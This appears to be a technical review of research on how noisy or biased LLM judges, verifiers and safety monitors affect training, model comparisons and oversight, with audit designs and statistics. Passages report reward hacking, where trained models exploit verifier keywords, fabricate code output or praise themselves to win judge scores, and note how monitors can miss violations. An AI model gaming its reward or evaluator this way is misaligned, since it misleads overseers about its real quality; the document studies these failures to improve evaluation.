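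Individual errors lower the final score more than group errors at the same rate. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of attempts individually, the score fell from 88.4% to 86.3%, but when they reversed 10% of whole groups, it fell only to 88.3%. One likely reason is that if all eight attempts in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group still leaves them equal, while reversing one makes a wrong program look far better than the rest. An LLM judge that scores attempts one by one will tend to make individual errors, so the group results probably understate the effect of its errors.

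The paper's title also overstates the certainty of its results. At 20% noise, the uncertainty runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up, so the experiment didn't test the effect of lasting blind spots. When they replaced the tests with an LLM judge, the result depended heavily on the judge. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 90.0% with real tests, but only 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The untrained model scored 48.7%, so training with the smaller judge produced only about half the gain from real tests. They ran the training only once with each judge.

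Tolerance of noise varies widely between models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, while Llama deteriorated at 50%. This matters because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Some of the apparent tolerance may not come from the rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. One suspected reason is that the model had seen the test problems before, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text.

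### Errors that a model can learn

A mistaken answer key is wrong in the same way every time the question comes up. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a maths dataset that earlier researchers had filled with a model's supposedly wrong answers, and found that 16.4% of them were right. Once they had removed the right answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained only on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct ones, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

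"Destructive" is a strong word for the milder conditions in this study. The model lost only 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong. Real mistakes did more harm in a second test, where models learned to turn questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang corrected 62% of a sample of 600 training examples, and five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the uncorrected sample than on the corrected one.

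A wrong entry in the answer key can mislead a model only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer, a distinction drawn in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026). If the key wrongly lists 7, training makes a model that occasionally answers 7 do so more often, but the question is wasted on a model that never gives that answer. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers came from the model they trained, so these were mistakes it already tended to make. Gupta and Joshi think this explains most of the apparent conflict with the studies that reversed rewards at random.

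In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors delayed training but hardly changed the final result. The researchers then made the verifier accept any answer containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

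The two words had such different effects because they go with different ways of answering. The model that learned to open with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the sum properly, while the one that learned to mention Python wrote code that was never run and made up its output.

Counting a verifier's errors before training doesn't show how much they will harm the trained model. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer, training levelled off early. When the verifier accepted near misses on one side only, it made fewer errors at the start but the trained model was worse, apparently because the model learned to aim too high or too low. Rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. A verifier that rejected every answer in English initially turned down almost every correct answer, but Qwen learned to reply in Chinese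 and then improved at arithmetic.

LLM judges can mislead training in the same way. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. They trained Qwen3-4B on an LLM judge's score plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model learned to get the bonus, starting between training steps 68 and 478, while the judge's score without the bonus stalled or fell. The table shows some results on separate tests.

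| Training | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Judge without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Training with the judge that rewarded self-praise made the model worse. Models learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. They never exploited two of the eight biases, perhaps because they hardly ever produced the favoured feature by chance.

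These biases were artificial, and half a point is a large bonus, but training with ordinary judges has produced similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the model's outputs became a stock opening phrase that the judge happened to accept. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Not every stable error ends this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a set of programming tests that naturally let some wrong programs through. According to Gupta and Joshi, the leaks inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not affect accuracy on other problems.

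In training, a very consistent judge can be worse than an erratic one with the same error rate. If several developers train with the same judge, their models may all develop the same fault.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

A developer can also improve results without training by having a model write 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score from the judge. Suppose the answers' true quality and the judge's errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the sum of the two, so scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.

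The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 points above average. Quality accounts for only half the variance of the scores, so on average half of that lead is luck, and the winner's true quality is only about 1.25 points above average.

The noisy judge is still useful. A random choice would have a quality of 0 on this scale and a perfect judge's choice would have 1.77, so the noisy judge achieves about 70% of the possible gain. But treating the winner's score as its quality doubles the apparent improvement. With 100 answers to choose from, the winner's score rises to 3.5 and its quality to 1.77, the same quality a perfect judge would get from 16 answers.

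The judge's errors matter more when the answers are closer in quality. Drafts by a single model might have a standard deviation in quality of only 0.5. If the same judge picked the best of 16 such drafts, its choice would have a quality of about 0.4, compared with 0.9 for a perfect judge's choice. The judge would give that draft a score of 2.0, five times the actual gain.

Random errors are no less harmful than stable ones here, because they can't average out over a single choice. But they are easy to detect. If the developer scores the winner again, a judge with random errors will give it about 1.25 on average, while a judge with stable errors will give it 2.5 again.

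### Which of two models is better?

To compare two models, researchers usually have one judge score both models' answers to the same questions. Anand's crossed study measured how small a difference this method can detect. The judge's severity and the questions' difficulty affect both models equally, so they cancel out. The difference in scores then reflects the true difference between the models, any bias the judge has towards one of them, and effects that vary from question to question.

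With n questions, m judges and one call each, the error variance of a model's average score is:

(model × judge) / m + (model × question) / n + (model × judge × question + repetition) / (m × n)

The first term is the variance from judges disagreeing about which models are better. Adding questions shrinks the other two terms towards zero, but the first doesn't depend on n. If one model's style earns it half a point more from one judge than from the others, that gap will remain however many questions are added. Only adding judges can average it out.

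The smallest detectable difference is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). If two models were equally good, their scores would differ by more than this only about 5% of the time. Anand calculated it for 14 models, each with three kinds of prompt, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand chose the questions in the table's fourth set because models' scores on them varied widely.

| Questions | Smallest detectable difference (one judge, 30 questions) | Judges needed, based on all nine | Judges needed, based on six current models |
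|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 1.24 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns give the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8, a conventional target, with 30 questions and three calls each. Restricting the panel to current models cuts the number for MT-Bench from 25 to 5. Replacing Anand's general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions and reference answers had about as large an effect, cutting the number from 18 to 3 on a matched set of judges and questions.

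Anand also collected 60 improvements that researchers had reported on scales of this kind. Their median was 0.28 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale. Even with each collection's full set of questions, the smallest detectable difference is at least 0.41 points. Seventeen of the improvements were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17, and all seventeen were smaller than the 0.54 points detectable with its 80 questions.

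These limits come from the nine-judge panel and are higher than they need to be. A rough calculation from the published variances gives an MT-Bench limit of about 0.39 for a current judge, if the true differences between models stay the same. That is still more than twice the median improvement.

Anand's limits are probably too pessimistic for the many papers that compare a model with a modified version of itself. Judges disagree about models partly because the models write differently. Two versions of one model may write much alike, so a judge's bias would largely cancel. The limits apply better to rankings of unrelated models. Anand estimates that one judge would get the order of neighbours in the true top ten wrong 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance.

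Anand had judges compare 12 systems directly with a fixed opponent, in both orders, and one judge was enough for a reliability above 0.9. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and 25 points more often in the worst case. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this type was 7.0 points, so testing in only one order could create or hide an improvement of typical size. Only about 16% of the papers Anand checked controlled for order.

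Even with balanced orders, 70% of the 53 improvements were below the smallest detectable difference, which was about 10 points for several hundred questions. The published variances imply that one judge could never detect a difference below about 9.2 points, however many questions it judged, which counts against Anand's explanation that there were too few questions. The high reliability comes mainly from comparing systems of very different ability, whose win rates ran from 10% to 87%. A method can rank such systems correctly and still be too coarse to detect a 7-point difference. The 9.2-point limit is uncertain because it is estimated from only 11 systems and four judges.

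Using more judges can make a result look more certain than it is if researchers count every vote as separate evidence, because judges tend to make mistakes on the same pairs of answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges each vote on the same 100 pairs. In up to 28% of their resampled comparisons, one system was significantly better when all 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but not when each pair counted once.

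### Monitoring a model in use

A monitor reads records of a model's work and flags those that seem to show a rule violation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records contain a violation, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 2% of the harmless records. It will miss 10 violations and raise 198 false alarms.

If the monitor's errors are random, it misses different records each time. Running it twice and flagging every record it flags at least once would reduce the expected misses from 10 to 1 and roughly double the false alarms to 392. If its errors are stable, a second run misses the same 10 violations and adds no false alarms. When the people or models under review can try again, unstable verdicts also give them a better chance of getting a lenient one.

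Developers also use monitors to track how often a model misbehaves. Gupta and Joshi's formula for average rewards applies here too:

share flagged = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true share

With the monitor above, if violations fall from 2% of records to 1%, the share flagged falls only from 3.8% to 2.9%, a drop of less than a quarter. If the provider also updates the monitor and its false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%, the share flagged rises slightly, to 3.9%, even though violations have halved.

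Random variation between calls is a minor problem when tracking the share of records flagged each month. Over 10,000 records, it typically moves that share by less than 0.2 percentage points. A lasting change in the monitor is much more serious, and harder to notice, because it looks like a change in the model being monitored.

A monitor's error rates can also change even if only the monitored model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. If a monitor behaves like that, its results may improve over time just because the newer model's mistakes are more convincing.

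When violations are rare, agreement between monitors is little evidence that they are reliable, because most of it may be due to chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this in real safety judgments. Raw agreement was high because the judges labelled nearly every case "safe", but agreement beyond chance was weak.

### Disagreement as a warning

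Inconsistency may help with oversight, because a developer can send a case to a person when a judge changes its verdict from call to call or when two judges disagree. Repeating the call does not reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. Sending cases with conflicting verdicts to a person only helps if they contain more errors than the rest, and if few errors remain among the cases where the verdicts agree.

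Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether a model's answer is more likely to be correct when the model gives it consistently. In a graduate course, 53 participants had GPT-4.1 models answer hard science and maths questions 50 times each. Agreement was the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one. Average agreement was always higher when the most common answer was correct, but the rank correlations between agreement and correctness were weak to moderate, from 0.20 to 0.59.

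The table shows the results for multiple-choice science questions. The last two columns follow from Ding's published averages, so they are approximate.

| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest | Share of all errors in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% | 61% |

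About two-thirds of the answers with low agreement were wrong, but high agreement was a poor sign that an answer was correct. For GPT-4.1, a person who reviewed only the 23% of questions with low agreement would find 29% of the errors, hardly more than by reviewing a random 23%. Low agreement was a better warning for the smaller model, whose answers contradicted each other more often. In a simulation, stopping as soon as a consensus emerged saved money by using 60% fewer calls, with no loss of accuracy.

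Participants wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded the exact model versions, so answers pooled across participants are not repeated draws from one set-up, as *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out. But Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions and a single prompt on 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate. In a small test of newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those.

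The error rates won't carry over to ordinary judging, because answering a question is different from judging an answer and Ding chose very hard questions. But answering and judging are connected. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a study of business and finance questions in which judges without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered themselves.

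Disagreement between different models might be a better warning if their mistakes are unrelated. But when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Each pair had only 12 to 15 such questions, so this is at most suggestive evidence that their mistakes are related.

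Hossain and colleagues provide stronger evidence, and from actual judging. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. The correlation ρ between judges' errors gives a rough measure of how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

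n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation was 0.56 for these three, so the panel was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.2, and that adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

Disagreement between judges is a good reason to have a person review a case. Agreement is a weak reason to skip review, because people who check only the disputed cases will never see the mistakes that all the judges share. These shared mistakes make up a larger part of the remaining errors when the judges are strong models.

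## Choosing and sizing an audit

For a developer who trains a model on a judge's scores, the biggest risk is errors the judge repeats. A developer who uses the scores to pick the best of a few drafts also needs to know how much a single score varies. No single audit measures both well. The table compares five audit designs, and the first three sizes are for an audit of 400 cases.

| Design | Needs | Detects | Misses | Rough size |
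|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | A sample of cases, with caching off | Occasion noise | Anything the judge does every time | 800–2,000 calls |
| Paired cases | An edit that leaves the merits alone, plus repeats as a baseline | Dependence on whatever the edit changes, such as wording or order | Irrelevant features nobody thought to change | 1,200–3,200 calls |
| Crossed panel | Several judges that all score every case more than once | Level, stable pattern and occasion noise | Errors that all the judges share | 7,200 calls (six judges, three calls each) |
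| Random assignment of live cases | Two or more judges in use, and a lottery for each case | Level noise | Stable pattern noise and occasion noise | Few extra calls, but thousands of cases |
| Recurring anchor set | Fixed cases and the judge's earlier verdicts on them | Changes in a judge over time | Errors that were there from the start | 20–100 calls per check |

The calls are cheap. Sunkavalli made 110,571 for about $460, or roughly 0.4 cents each. At that price the panel in the table would cost about $30, though judges that reason at length cost more. The larger expense is usually the time people spend checking that each edit left the merits unchanged, even when software such as RAND's harness writes the edits.

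Random assignment suits a platform that already uses two moderators. If one removes 10% of posts and the other 13%, each must handle about 1,800 posts for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Even then, the gap is only a lower bound on how often the two would disagree about the same post, as Fischman showed for courts. A second AI verdict costs little, so it is usually better to send a sample of posts to both moderators and act on only one verdict.

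An anchor set can be small if the aim is to detect a change in severity, because the same essays are graded each time and the differences in their quality cancel out. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's monitor detected four of the five shifts between model versions. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points on a 1,000-point scale, takes about 100 essays. A new version can also rank essays differently without changing the average, so it is worth comparing the marks essay by essay as well.

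With a crossed panel, the main decision is how to divide the calls between judges, cases and repeats. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, two judges with 30 questions reached a reliability of 0.75, the same as one judge with 77. A single judge could not have reached 0.80 with any number of questions. In Kishore's simulated data, one call to one model had a reliability of 0.74. Five identical calls raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

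### More cases or more repeats?

Suppose that a platform tests an AI moderator on two random sets of 400 posts. It sends every post in one set twice, unchanged, and the verdict changes on 24 of them (6%). It sends every post in the other set once as written and once paraphrased, and the verdict changes on 40 (10%). Paraphrasing therefore seems to change an extra 4% of verdicts. The standard error of that difference is:

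√(0.06 × 0.94 / 400 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.019

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points. It barely excludes zero, so the effect is barely established. Paraphrasing might hardly matter, or it might change more verdicts than the moderator's ordinary noise does. If the true excess is 4 points, an audit of this size has only about a 55% chance of detecting it.

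The next table shows how other designs would perform if the excess stayed at 4 points. The last three rows use the same posts for both tests, so they depend on an assumption about which posts are unstable. The assumption is that 12% of posts are toss-ups, on which the moderator picks a verdict at random whatever the wording, and that the paraphrase always reverses the verdict on another 4%. This gives the observed rates of 6% and 10%.

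| Posts | Calls | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of 400 (the original audit) | 1,600 | 0.2 to 7.8 |
| Two sets of 800 | 3,200 | 1.3 to 6.7 |
| Two sets of 1,600 | 6,400 | 2.1 to 5.9 |
| One set of 400, original twice and paraphrase once | 1,200 | 0.9 to 7.1 |
| One set of 400, each version five times | 4,000 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| One set of 1,333, original twice and paraphrase once | 4,000 | 2.3 to 5.7 |

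Using the same posts for both tests gives a narrower interval with fewer calls. Toss-up posts raise both flip rates, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels some of the random variation in which posts the platform drew.

Repeats help less than new posts because they give no information about other posts, only a more exact measure of instability on the posts already sampled. If the platform kept its two separate sets and called the moderator on each post an unlimited number of times, the interval would shrink only to about 1.1 to 6.9, which is wider than with twice as many posts. Repeats are more useful when cases are scarce, for example because a lawyer has to check every paraphrase.

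Repeated calls also allow a more sensitive comparison than counting flips. In simulations for *Compared to What?* (2026), measures that compared the probability of each answer case by case detected nearly every effect in conditions where the flip rate detected almost none. Some providers return these probabilities. If a provider doesn't, an investigator has to estimate them from repeated calls.

Published sample sizes can be too small for an audit like this one. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, calculate that 185 cases are enough to detect a rise of 5 points above a noise floor of 5%, and 477 for a rise of 3 points. They assume that the noise floor, which is the flip rate on identical repeats, is known exactly. Under that assumption, the platform would need about 320 paraphrased posts. Because it has to estimate the floor from separate posts, it needs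 about 720 posts in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 400 posts in each set were ten replies to each of 40 news stories, and flips on the same story had a correlation of 0.1, each set would provide only as much information as about 210 independent posts. The original interval would widen, running from −1.2 to 9.2 points, and the platform could no longer conclude that paraphrasing had any effect.

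### Which cases to test

Most flips happen on close cases. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) reports the same for pairs of answers shown in both orders. An investigator testing whether a judge is sensitive to something should therefore choose cases near the decision threshold. If the pass mark is 600, these might be essays whose scores average between 550 and 650 over several calls.

A judge's flip rate on ambiguous cases is a poor guide to its flip rate in ordinary use, where most cases may be clear. Weng and colleagues drew half of one sample from ambiguous records of AI agents at work and half from clear ones, although only about 10% of the collection was ambiguous. If a judge changed 20% of its verdicts on ambiguous cases and 2% on clear ones, its flip rate would be 11% on the balanced sample but 3.8% across the whole collection.

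To estimate a judge's flip rate in use, an investigator needs a random sample of the cases it receives. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because a judge's ranking can change greatly from one to another. Among 21 judges that Norman and colleagues ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Even a random sample can miss rare problems, since a judge with no flips in 300 cases could still have a true flip rate of up to about 1%.

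A report should give the two rates separately, because a single average depends on how many close cases the investigator included. The flip rate also depends on how the investigator identified the close cases. Choosing cases on which the judge has just changed its verdict, and then counting those same changes, guarantees a high rate. Counting changes only on fresh calls avoids this problem. Weng and colleagues avoided it by classing a case as ambiguous when its strict and lenient human labels differed, so the judges' behaviour did not affect the selection.

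### Ways to get the wrong answer

Caching can make a harmless edit look damaging. If the cache returned stored answers for 99.8% of the platform's repeated requests, as happened at first to Anand, the measured noise floor would fall from 6% to almost zero. The paraphrased posts would not be in the cache, so their flip rate would stay at 10% and the apparent effect of paraphrasing would rise from 4 points to 10. Anand found the problem by logging each response's identifier.

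The baseline also has to compare verdicts the same way the test does. If a judge gives a minority verdict in 10% of calls, two single calls differ 18% of the time, but a single call differs from the majority of three others only about 12% of the time. An investigator who compares a single call on the edited version with the majority of three calls on the original, then subtracts the 18%, will conclude that a harmless edit makes the judge more consistent.

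High raw agreement with people can hide a different weakness. Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. The gap is probably due more to ties than to chance agreement. With three equally common labels, a kappa of 0.48 would mean that the judge matched about 65% of all the human verdicts. If the 85% excludes ties, and a third of the verdicts were ties, the judge recognised only about a quarter of them. That is a serious fault in a judge that should treat equally good answers alike. Calculating both figures on the same cases and reporting agreement on ties separately would reveal this fault.

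Some reliability statistics mostly reflect the test cases rather than the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently a test's items rank the things being tested, was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied. Haiku's error rates were more informative. It accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

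Zhu's software could not read 30 of the 210 outputs. All 30 came from three of the 15 questions, including every output for two of them. Anand set the limit on output length too low, so reasoning models returned empty replies and one judge was lost entirely. The rate of invalid outputs can also depend on the instructions. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave one model two versions of its instructions. Their software rejected 188 of 306 replies under one version and 23 of 306 under the other. The rejected replies contained a verdict, but with extra formatting marks around it.

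Kishore found that deleting 3% of ratings at random hardly changed the results, but real failures tend to cluster. If 20 of the platform's 400 paraphrased posts produced no valid verdict and 38 of the other 380 verdicts changed, dropping the 20 would give a flip rate of 10%. Counting them all as unchanged would give 9.5% and counting them all as changed would give 14.5%, a range wider than the effect the platform was trying to measure.

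A pass mark set without measuring the noise floor may be impossible to meet, as Zhu and Zhang learned. A floor measured on another judge doesn't help, because *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that flip rates vary widely between models. It is safer to measure the judge's own floor in a pilot, define the pass mark as an excess over that floor, and then collect the main data.

### A protocol and a datasheet

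Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before anyone puts a judge into use:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside any raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders, and report how far the first position's share of wins is from half.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with human preferences and one with objectively correct answers.
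5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that the position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol is easy to follow where labelled benchmarks exist, but its last check is too lenient. GPT-4o-mini passes it on MT-Bench with a position bias of 0.047, although swapping the order of the answers changed 12.7% of its verdicts. That flip rate is a better test. If the judge will run at a higher temperature, repeats at temperature 0 will understate its noise.

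The Judge Datasheet that Usami and colleagues propose treats the judge as a measuring instrument. Its first measurement is *dark current*, named after the signal a camera sensor produces in complete darkness. The judge compares two blank or identical answers and may declare a tie, and the datasheet records how often the judge picks a winner anyway.

The next part gives the judge pairs of differently worded answers that contain the same required points, and shows each pair in both orders. If the judge picks the same answer both times, it has a stable preference for some feature of the wording. If it picks the same position both times, it is responding to the order. The table shows results for three downloadable models.

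| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a winner between blank or identical answers | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Picks a winner between equally good answers | 100% | 99% | 26% |
| Picks the same answer in both orders | 3% | 45% | 0% |
| Picks the same position in both orders | 97% | 53% | 8% |

Two-thirds of the 120 calls used just two prompts, one with empty answers and one with blank spaces, so Llama's 67% is not a rate over varied inputs.

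A third part measures how small a difference in quality the judge can detect. Each task has five required points, and a better answer contains everything in a worse one plus at least one more point. When the better answer had one extra point, Qwen 32B chose it 94% of the time, compared with 61% for Llama. Usami and colleagues then told Qwen to declare a tie unless the difference went beyond wording and style. It stopped picking winners between equally good answers, but it also recognised a one-point advantage only 50% of the time and declared a tie in the other cases. The instruction made Qwen more cautious but no better at telling answers apart. The full set of comparisons takes about 540 calls per judge.

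The protocol and the datasheet differ in what they test a judge on. Norman and colleagues rely on benchmarks with human or correct labels, which resemble real work but may contain mistakes and unclear ties. Usami and colleagues build answers whose ranking is known in advance, so they need no human labels. However, a judge that can count points on a checklist may still be poor at judging an essay. They also set no general pass mark, arguing that whether a preference for clear writing is a fault or a virtue depends on the use.

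The datasheet also doesn't require showing the judge the same pair in the same order more than once, so random choices can look like lasting preferences. A judge choosing at random would pick the same answer in both orders for half the pairs and the same position for the other half, which is close to Qwen 14B's result. The three runs in Norman and colleagues' protocol would reveal that such a judge was choosing at random. The datasheet is better at showing how a judge handles equal answers, which the protocol tests only if a benchmark contains ties.

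Neither tests whether the judge's verdicts change when its instructions are reworded but keep the same meaning. Weng and colleagues cover this in their *Judge Card*, a reporting form for judges that decide whether an AI agent broke a safety policy. It takes eight calls per case, three with the original policy and five with rewritten ones. Rewrites that kept the meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise floor, while switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71%. The paper calls these responses comparable in strength, but its own figures contradict this. The card also combines its results into one score, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.70, but the separate figures are more useful for deciding whether to rewrite the policy or replace the judge.

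## Trials of ways to reduce inconsistency

The easiest remedies deal with occasion noise. Lowering the temperature makes a judge more likely to repeat its verdict on the same case, although close verdicts then depend more on the wording of the instructions. Running a downloadable model with batch-invariant software can also help, though it didn't fully work under a heavy load. Taking the majority verdict from several calls can be used with any judge.

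### Repeated voting

Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict on a case with probability p. A majority of three calls gives the same verdict if all three calls do, or if exactly two do. The probability of this is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Yagubyan's two judges gave their usual verdict in about 86% of calls. At that rate, at least two of three independent calls would give the usual verdict about 95% of the time (0.64 for all three plus 0.31 for exactly two). But when Yagubyan drew random sets of calls from the 50 recorded for each question, it took about three votes to match the majority of all 50 90% of the time, and 11 votes to match it 95% of the time.

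The formula is too optimistic because it applies the 86% figure to every question. Fourteen of the 29 questions had an average flip rate of 2.9%, and three votes were enough to reach 95% on them. The other 15 had an average flip rate of 23.6%. For those, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 votes did not reach 95%.

The closest questions take many repeated votes to settle. If a judge gives its usual verdict 60% of the time, a majority vote of three gives that verdict 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 gives it 75% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 65 votes. Yagubyan suggests calling the judge five to ten times on every question, then 20 to 50 times on those where the votes are divided. Reporting a tie may be more sensible for a 60–40 split.

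Voting doesn't remove bias and can amplify it. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, a majority vote of 11 calls will pick it 99% of the time. If the judge picks the wrong answer to a particular question 60% of the time, a majority of 11 will be wrong 75% of the time. Position bias is an exception if half the calls show the answers in each order, because a judge that always picks the first answer will then produce a tie.

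### Why a jury gains so little accuracy

Voting makes a judge more accurate only if the mistakes differ from vote to vote. Yang and colleagues tested this with juries of repeated calls to one model at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, the collection of misleading answer pairs, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

They explain the result with a model in which the chance q that a vote is correct varies from case to case. It is near 1 when the judge finds a case easy and near 0 when the judge misreads it every time. The model draws q from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

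q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same case. When ρ is near 0, q is close to p for every case, so the votes are effectively independent. When ρ is near 1, q is almost always close to 0 or 1, so later votes merely repeat the first. The jury's accuracy is the chance that most of its votes are correct, averaged over the distribution of q. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the model gives these accuracies:

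| Error correlation ρ | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 70.0% | 70.1% |

On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues estimated correlations between votes of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax juries. Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on PandaLM. Accounting for the correlation reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. Because the correlations were estimated from the same votes, the close fit shows that the model describes juries well, but not that it can predict the accuracy of a new jury.

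The model also explains why the most repeatable judges gain least from voting. A judge that gives the same verdict every time repeats its mistakes, so voting can't correct them.

### Panels of different judges

A panel of different models can also reduce level noise and stable pattern noise, which repeated calls to the same model do not. Based on Sunkavalli's variances for the Brazilian essays, when two randomly chosen judges mark equally good essays, the standard deviation of the gap between their marks is about 139 points. Averaging three calls to each judge reduces it only to about 130, while having three randomly chosen judges mark each essay reduces it to about 80.

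Using either the same panel or the same single judge for every student would prevent grades from depending on which judge a student happened to get. The case for a panel therefore depends on whether its combined verdicts are better than those of a single good judge, and in trials the advantage has been small.

Feng and colleagues used Sage to compare two panels with their most consistent members. They also tested debate, in which several copies of one model take roles such as critic and scientist, exchange arguments and then give a verdict. The table shows how often swapping the order of the answers produced conflicting verdicts.

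| Method | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Three stronger models, compared with the best member | 7.2% → 6.7% | 25.0% → 24.5% |
| Three weaker models, compared with the best member | 13.3% → 11.6% | 41.5% → 40.0% |
| Debate, Qwen3 4B | 12.9% → 33.4% | 38.6% → 65.1% |
| Debate, Qwen3 30B | 18.0% → 26.1% | 64.9% → 51.8% |

The panels helped least on the hard set, where judges are least consistent. The stronger panel improved by half a point there, not much more than the difference chance can produce between two complete runs of one judge. On the easy set, the weaker panel still had more conflicts than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone (8.7%), so replacing its judges with that model would have helped more than combining them.

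*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured accuracy on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On three sets of questions, the nine-model panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. The comparison slightly favors the single judge, because it was chosen based on its results on the same questions.

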